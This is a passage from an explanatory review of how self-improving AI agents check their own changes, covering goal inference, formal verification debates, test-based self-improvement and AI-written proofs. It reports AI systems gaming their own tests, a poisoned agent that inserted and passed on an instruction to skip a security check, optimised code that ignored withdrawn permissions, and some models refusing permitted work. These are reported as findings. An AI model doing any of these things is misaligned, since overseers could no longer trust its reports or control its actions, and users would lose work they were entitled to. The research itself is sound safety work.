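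He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at either end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs, rounded. The last column shows the result of applying the same translation to a different goal, standing on the third square from the left.

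| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's own goal, the agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to the fourth square. This is correct if the makers meant "next to the right-hand end", but wrong if they meant "two steps from the left-hand end", perhaps because a charger is there. Both descriptions referred to the same square in the old corridor, so the makers had no reason to say which they meant.

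An agent that reorganises its memory also needs a link between old and new states, but in that case a prover can show that the two versions match exactly. Four squares can't be matched exactly with five, so the choice of φ depends partly on a judgement about what the goal was for, which can't be settled by proof.

The makers could avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because makers care about the world, and an input is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Similarly, a compiler proof still holds after an ontological crisis because it concerns only inputs and outputs and doesn't depend on what the agent believes about atoms or people.

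De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. He also leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors are replaced.

### What behaviour reveals about goals

If the terms of a goal no longer fit, the makers can't work out the goal from the agent's behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about how an AI system might learn what humans want, but the argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives its goal, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. If the agent's policy is π, then p(R) = π.

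For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. A planner that returns π for every reward function proves this. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help identify its reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

We can't tell a goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward function. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which does with R whatever p would do with −R. The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R), and its description is hardly any longer. A planner that ignores its reward is also among the simplest explanations.

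Three designs for the warehouse robot show why this matters. Each gives the same commands as the others until someone improves its planner.

| Planner | Stored goal | Behaviour now | Behaviour with a competent planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action for its goal | Protect people | Stops for people | Stops for people |
| Picks the worst action for its goal | Hit people | Stops for people | Drives into people |
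| Ignores its goal | None | Stops for people | Unpredictable |

Suppose a robot changes from the first design to the second. A checker that requires the same behaviour accepts the change. The robot then considers switching to a competent planner, and a checker that requires higher expected utility under its current utility function accepts that too. Both checkers applied their tests correctly, yet the robot now drives into people. The makers can prevent this by also requiring the stored utility function to stay the same, provided they wrote it as a separate component. But a trained neural network may have no component that anyone can identify as its goal.

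A less contrived example than a planner that always picks the worst action is a warehouse where everyone wears an orange vest. One controller stops for people and another stops for orange vests. They behave the same way in a million encounters, but when a visitor arrives without a vest, only the first controller stops. AI researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for self-improving agents, cites it as a reason to let an agent set its own subgoals but require its owner's approval to change its basic mission.

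A proof that two controllers behave alike on every possible input would rule out a switch from people to vests, but it wouldn't show which of these the makers had built the original controller to respond to.

Exact preservation keeps mistakes as well as goals, and behaviour doesn't show which is which. Suppose the robot never uses aisle 7. This could be a bug, or the makers may have wanted quiet for someone who works there. If the makers want a checker that lets the robot correct mistakes but not change its goals, they have to tell the checker whether avoiding aisle 7 is a mistake or a goal.

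The same problem arises with human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An agent that copied these people exactly would copy the bias. To serve their preferences instead, it would have to decide how much of each price was due to the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such decisions require "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, but an agent can't learn them from observation alone.

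Flaws can also persist without exact copying. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which corrupted test tasks led a self-improving system to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code even after further development on clean tasks.

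### Can anyone specify safety?

If a proof about the robot's inputs and outputs isn't enough, the makers could try to prove something about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model supplies E, and the safety specification states R directly.

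The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. For the robot, the model could include visitors of every height and how often the sensor misses each, and the verifier might prove that collisions occur less than once in a million hours. The model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution where possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark argues that human-level general AI without such limits should be illegal, just as it is already illegal to sell drugs without them.

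In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will obtain strong guarantees of this kind soon. He points out that proofs are about symbols, and models of the physical world are only approximations. Engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but this did not show that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis he cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

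Other threats are much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA synthesis machines that come with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He also asks how a buyer could know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

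One commenter objected that Dickson had overstated the proposal's ambition. Its supporters had suggested machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, a much narrower requirement than never making anything harmful. This is a good objection, because comparing a DNA sequence with a list requires little biology. But such a check wouldn't protect against a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

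In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but replied that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. Melo and colleagues later gave the same reply to a different objection. Omohundro also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and cited experts who thought AI would match a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that level, so the difficulty of finding proofs is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. But Dickson had already argued that modelling and specification were the harder part.

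Another participant, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, gave the clearest example of what is missing. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. Its users might also want a proof that it will never send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. To state this requirement formally, they would have to describe every way the program's actions could damage something else. This is hard even when everything involved is software, and harder when biology is involved, because biology is far less predictable.

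Omohundro then explained that his aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, for example by proving that a system can't leak its cryptographic keys. A participant welcomed this as a useful addition to work on AI goals, but pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. But building a formal model, unlike such a discussion, requires people to state their assumptions precisely enough for others to challenge them.

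Dalrymple's own research programme, Safeguarded AI, has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme, which originally concentrated on AI that controls physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that it would instead build general tools for proofs, and that his leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations. He gave the speed of AI progress as the reason, not the critics' arguments, but a firewall avoids much of their criticism. Its requirement is about which messages get through, and the firewall itself handles those messages, so the proof needs few assumptions about the rest of the world.

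There is good evidence that verification works for such systems. An earlier American programme put verified components into real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that verification can secure many vulnerable components, for instance by confining an AI agent to approved systems, though it can't remove every risk.

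In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann wrote that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also working on ways for people to examine specifications, and for those affected to discuss which risks are acceptable. It will use monitors to check whether observations fit the model of the environment. Supporters and critics now largely agree that the difficulty lies in the specifications and assumptions, but they still disagree about how far anyone can overcome it.

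AI can help write specifications, but not yet reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. In one of the studies, blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete tasks safely.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental and not only practical. Part of the argument is that even simple versions of a system's task of verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so probably no method solves them quickly in every case. As with Rice's theorem, designers may be able to avoid the hard cases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee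 under stated assumptions, but that current techniques can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

Kumar and Fallenstein had identified the gap in 2017, in the slides that described their Botworld agent. They called proofs for AI "premature" because the specifications were still unclear, and ended with "Specifications Needed!" They also suggested designing systems so that a broad requirement depends only on the correctness of a few small parts, as the security of the seL4 kernel does. The warehouse robot could have a bumper that cuts the motor's power on contact, and a top speed too low to injure anyone. Its safety would then depend on the bumper, the motor and the speed limit, and no longer on the visitors' height. It is much harder to see which small parts could ensure a goal such as not misleading people.

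## How do today's self-improving AI systems check their changes?

Most self-improving AI systems today check their changes with test tasks, without a formal specification or a proof. An agent changes its own code, the new version attempts the tasks, and its score helps decide what happens next. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, sort such systems by whether they change a trained model or the harness around it. Harness changes are usually faster and easier to reverse, and most of the systems below make only those.

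### Tests instead of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests because they thought such proofs were impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help one language model and confuse another, so nobody can prove in advance that adding it will help.

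Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle 80 times:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
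3. The new agent attempts programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The SWE-bench harness also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the run had not used, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

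The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents. The best SWE-bench agent had two such ancestors, so requiring an improvement at every step would have eliminated its lineage. This tolerance does little harm in a sandbox, where nobody relies on the agents. But a system that has to work while it improves also needs a stricter rule for the version it runs.

Later systems changed how the search uses its tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify by their descendants' results. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. With the same language model and the same number of tests, Mendel raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, and Huxley raised it to 77.9%. The team then tried both harnesses on SWE-bench Pro,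 a harder benchmark. The original agent scored 16.7%, Mendel's harness scored 26.7% and Huxley's scored 13.3%, so Huxley's large gain on Polyglot did not carry over.

A self-improving system can also change its evaluator. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent. AIDE² instead keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

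In November 2026, a team that includes Schmidhuber removed the test tasks from the self-improvement loop. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes a system called ELITE, which makes several separate changes to the same parent agent. A language model reads the resulting programs, decides which changes fit together and writes them into one new agent. ELITE accepts this agent if it compiles, loads and passes a few basic checks, such as whether it can call its tools.

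ELITE raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. Darwin and Huxley scored slightly higher in the same experiment, at 86.7% and 88.3%, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. ELITE's performance collapsed when the team removed the basic checks on individual changes. These checks are much weaker than semantic preservation, since a program can compile, load and call its tools but still do the wrong thing. Beyond these checks, ELITE relied on the language model's judgement, which was apparently good in this experiment but is not guaranteed to be good in future runs.

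### Statistical certificates

A new version can beat the old one by luck. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that a system is ever misled in this way. Let U(*s*) be the average score of version *s* on tasks drawn from a fixed distribution. The system replaces *s* with a candidate *c* only after a statistical test on fresh tasks supports U(*c*) > U(*s*). The makers choose a total risk δ, such as 5%, and one schedule allows the *k*th test to accept a candidate that is no better with probability at most

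αₖ = δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

Like the 0.01/*n*² schedule in an earlier section, these limits have a finite sum. That sum is δ, so the chance of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ.

Suppose the warehouse robot's old and new controllers attempt the same tasks, and the makers count only the tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. If the controllers are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning each counted task. With δ = 5%, the first test may have an error probability of at most 2.5%. The new controller would pass with six wins and no losses, because the chance of that by luck is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. By the hundredth test, the allowed error probability is about 0.0005%, so the new controller would need 18 wins without a loss.

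The certificate covers only the score U, so it doesn't cover collisions if U leaves them out. It also covers only the object that the makers tested, so a certificate for a trained network doesn't cover the training procedure, which might produce a worse network next time. The evaluator, the test data and the record of risk already used must stay out of the agent's reach. Even when these conditions are met, the system may never accept a change.

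Wu and colleagues measured the effect of skipping this test in a simulation where they knew the true value of every change. One policy accepted any change that looked better in eight comparisons. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement, though some of these changes made no difference. Their own method adds a confirmation test of up to 1,024 comparisons for each promising change. It makes fewer mistakes, but requires more testing and misses some improvements.

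### A limit on what the agent can memorise

A good score on familiar examples means less if the agent has become able to memorise them. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that may enlarge the family of rules it can learn. The family's capacity can be measured, for example, by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A robot that can store any table of 1,000 labelled pictures can fit any labels for those pictures, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will label a new picture correctly.

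They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever the examples' distribution, if and only if the capacity of every family it can reach stays below some fixed limit. Their "Two-Gate" rule enforces such a limit. It accepts a change only if both conditions hold:

- **Validation:** the error measured on separate data falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new rule belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

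Here ε is a margin of error that, with high probability, holds for every rule in the family at once, and τ is the smallest improvement the makers will accept. If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1, a new rule can replace one with a measured error of 20% only if its own measured error is 13% or less. The old rule's true error is then at least 17% and the new one's at most 16%, so the change is a real improvement. The makers can reuse the same validation data for every change because ε holds for the whole family.

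Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least one point, so a robot that starts at 20% can accept at most 20 changes. The bigger problem is the amount of data required. The margin ε is roughly proportional to √(K/*n*), where K is the capacity and *n* is the number of validation examples. Ignoring constant factors, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,100 examples per unit of capacity. A capacity of a billion, which is modest for a modern language model, would require over a trillion. Large networks often work well on new cases without any such guarantee, so this rule would probably reject many useful ones.

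### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can pass them without improving. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests used to score it. The team also ran the programs in hidden games with slightly different conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous action.

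All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-awarded score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest had a self-awarded score of 1 but scored 0 in the hidden games, where random play scores 68.4. Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one but later overwrote it, while their tests changed along with the program and kept passing.

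Stricter rules for the tests didn't reliably help. In the game Breakout, the team tried forbidding the models to weaken their tests and, separately, requiring each program to beat a trivial program. Each rule led to worse play for four of six models than having no rule.

The team's solution is a hidden audit. An outside program runs the old and new versions in secret games and restores the old version, along with its tests, if the new one is clearly worse. The agent learns only whether its change was accepted. The audit improved the Breakout results for all six models, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 7.9 to 30.0. Secrecy seemed to matter, since one model's result fell from 35.1 to 12.7 when it could see the audit scores, though results varied widely between runs.

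A smaller comparison gave four models the same number of attempts under each rule.

| Who decides whether to keep a change? | Average final score | Average loss from the best version found |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| The hidden audit | 15.4 | 0.4 |

Here most of the benefit came from being able to refuse a change, even when the decision was based on the agent's own tests. The larger experiment favours the hidden audit more clearly, but the methods in it didn't all get the same number of attempts. The audit can also be wrong. It once accepted a version whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, while its score in the final hidden games fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

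### When permission rules change

Outside tests can go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to make authorisation programs more efficient. Before every protected action, the original program checked that the user still had permission. One optimised program stored the answer and checked again only when the version number of the user's token, a kind of digital pass, had changed. It passed all the tests. The team then let one person grant permission to another and later withdraw it without changing the token's version. The optimised program kept acting after the permission was withdrawn, while the original remained correct.

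This optimisation could also have been proved correct, because the two programs allowed exactly the same actions as long as permission could change only when the token's version did. The new rule made that assumption false, as the school visit did with the warehouse robot's assumption about people's height. It affected 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised. Claude Sonnet 4.5's optimised programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

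In a second experiment, the team combined its tests with the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old scores, although each of those archives also contained a correct program. When the system rescored its archive with the current tests, it selected no program that failed them. Three of the 48 programs still acted without permission in combinations of events that the tests had left out.

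Rejecting bad changes doesn't necessarily stop a bad program, because a common rule keeps the current program running if it and all its proposed replacements fail. It is safer to restore an earlier version that passes the current tests, or to pause if there isn't one. Repairs also worked better when they started from the original code. After six generations of edits, 14 of the same 42 failed programs were still unsafe when the edits started from the failed code, compared with only one when they started from the original. Programs could still improve safely. With full testing, or with a return to earlier versions that still passed, the final programs were all correct and used on average over 43% fewer resources to run, not counting the tests.

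### Why a trained network doesn't fit the compiler model

An authorisation program is ordinary code, and someone can write down what it should do. A trained neural network also has an exact meaning, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it calculates an output from an input. A verified compiler could preserve that calculation, but developers usually accept small changes to it to make the network run faster.

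Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can affect the result. Suppose a processor keeps three digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Compilers for neural networks may reorder sums this way to compute them faster. The difference is usually harmless, but it can reverse the answer if the robot's network gives "person" and "curtain" almost equal scores.

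Compression changes more, since it may store each weight with fewer digits or delete some weights. The new network therefore isn't a refinement of the old one. Developers typically check that average accuracy has hardly fallen, but an average can hide a serious loss. If one picture in 1,000 shows a child, a compressed network that misses every child loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A prover could instead try to show that no output changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof would cover the pictures of children, but small changes could still add up over many rounds of compression.

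Retraining is harder still, because it is meant to change what the network does, and no source program specifies which arrangements of pixels show a person. The training pictures give the right answer only for themselves. The old network could serve as the source, but then the new one would have to reproduce its mistakes, which would rule out the improvement. Side effects are also hard to predict. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that further training, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

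### Proof is getting cheaper

AI has made proofs about ordinary code much easier to obtain. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. People spent 20 person-years verifying the seL4 kernel, but their proof covers everything the kernel should do, while many of Claude's proofs cover narrower properties, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a certain size.

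A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though a person still had to devise the new proof strategies. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents produced over 1,200 theorems about three real codebases with almost no human work, and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

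AI now writes verified compilers too, a kind of work that took CompCert's developers about three person-years:

- Rinard (2026) presents Axon, a compiler whose code and correctness proofs Claude Code wrote entirely in Lean.
- Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, which compiles programs for the Ethereum blockchain. Its proof shows that the output of its back end gives the same results as the code it receives, for all inputs.
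- de Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with five proved optimisations and 52 theorems. He wrote none of the code.

The last two handle much simpler languages than C. Agents have also built a C compiler, described in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). The compiler can compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor but has no correctness proof.

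Someone still has to specify what a proof should establish. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a favourable case, in which software automatically generated the specifications for 1,276 translations that would have taken people an estimated 2.5 years of work to verify. This worked because the original determines what counts as a correct translation, but there is no such original when the request is to make an agent better at its job.

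Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the trusted base, the components assumed to be correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the verified program needs to run. An agent that produces thousands of proofs with the same tools relies on the same runtime every time.

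### What proof could cover now

In a coding agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine, most of the software around the language model is ordinary code, and developers could now realistically prove important properties of that code.

| Part | What a proof could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Editing tool | It changes only the files and lines it receives | Whether the edit is a good idea |
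| Permission check | No protected action runs without permission under the current rules | Whether the rules are right |
| Update mechanism | Only versions that pass the current checks run, and the agent can't alter those checks | Whether the checks measure the right things |
| Language model | The running code performs the calculation that the weights define | Whether its answers are true, safe or useful |

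Permission checks are a realistic place to start. The slides of *Lean* already list Cedar, Amazon's authorisation system, as an example of verified software.

The update mechanism may be the most valuable part to verify, because it is small and every later version depends on it. Its makers could prove the invariant "the running program has passed the current tests, or nothing is running". The mechanism would have to pause the program whenever the tests changed and install only versions that passed the new tests. In the authorisation experiment, this would have replaced all 22 unsafe programs, though not the three that failed only in untested combinations of events. The makers of a statistical system could also prove that its record of risk never exceeds δ.

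A self-improving system can use both proofs and tests to search for better agents. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* points out that natural selection evaluates individuals only on the lives they actually lead, whereas verification can evaluate a candidate in all possible scenarios in advance. For example, a coding system could require a proof that each new agent writes only to its own folder, then use a benchmark to choose among the agents that qualify.

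Such limits apply only to actions an agent takes through a tool. A permission check that has been proved correct can stop an agent from deleting a customer's records. But if the agent persuades an employee with permission that the records are worthless, the check will correctly let the employee delete them.
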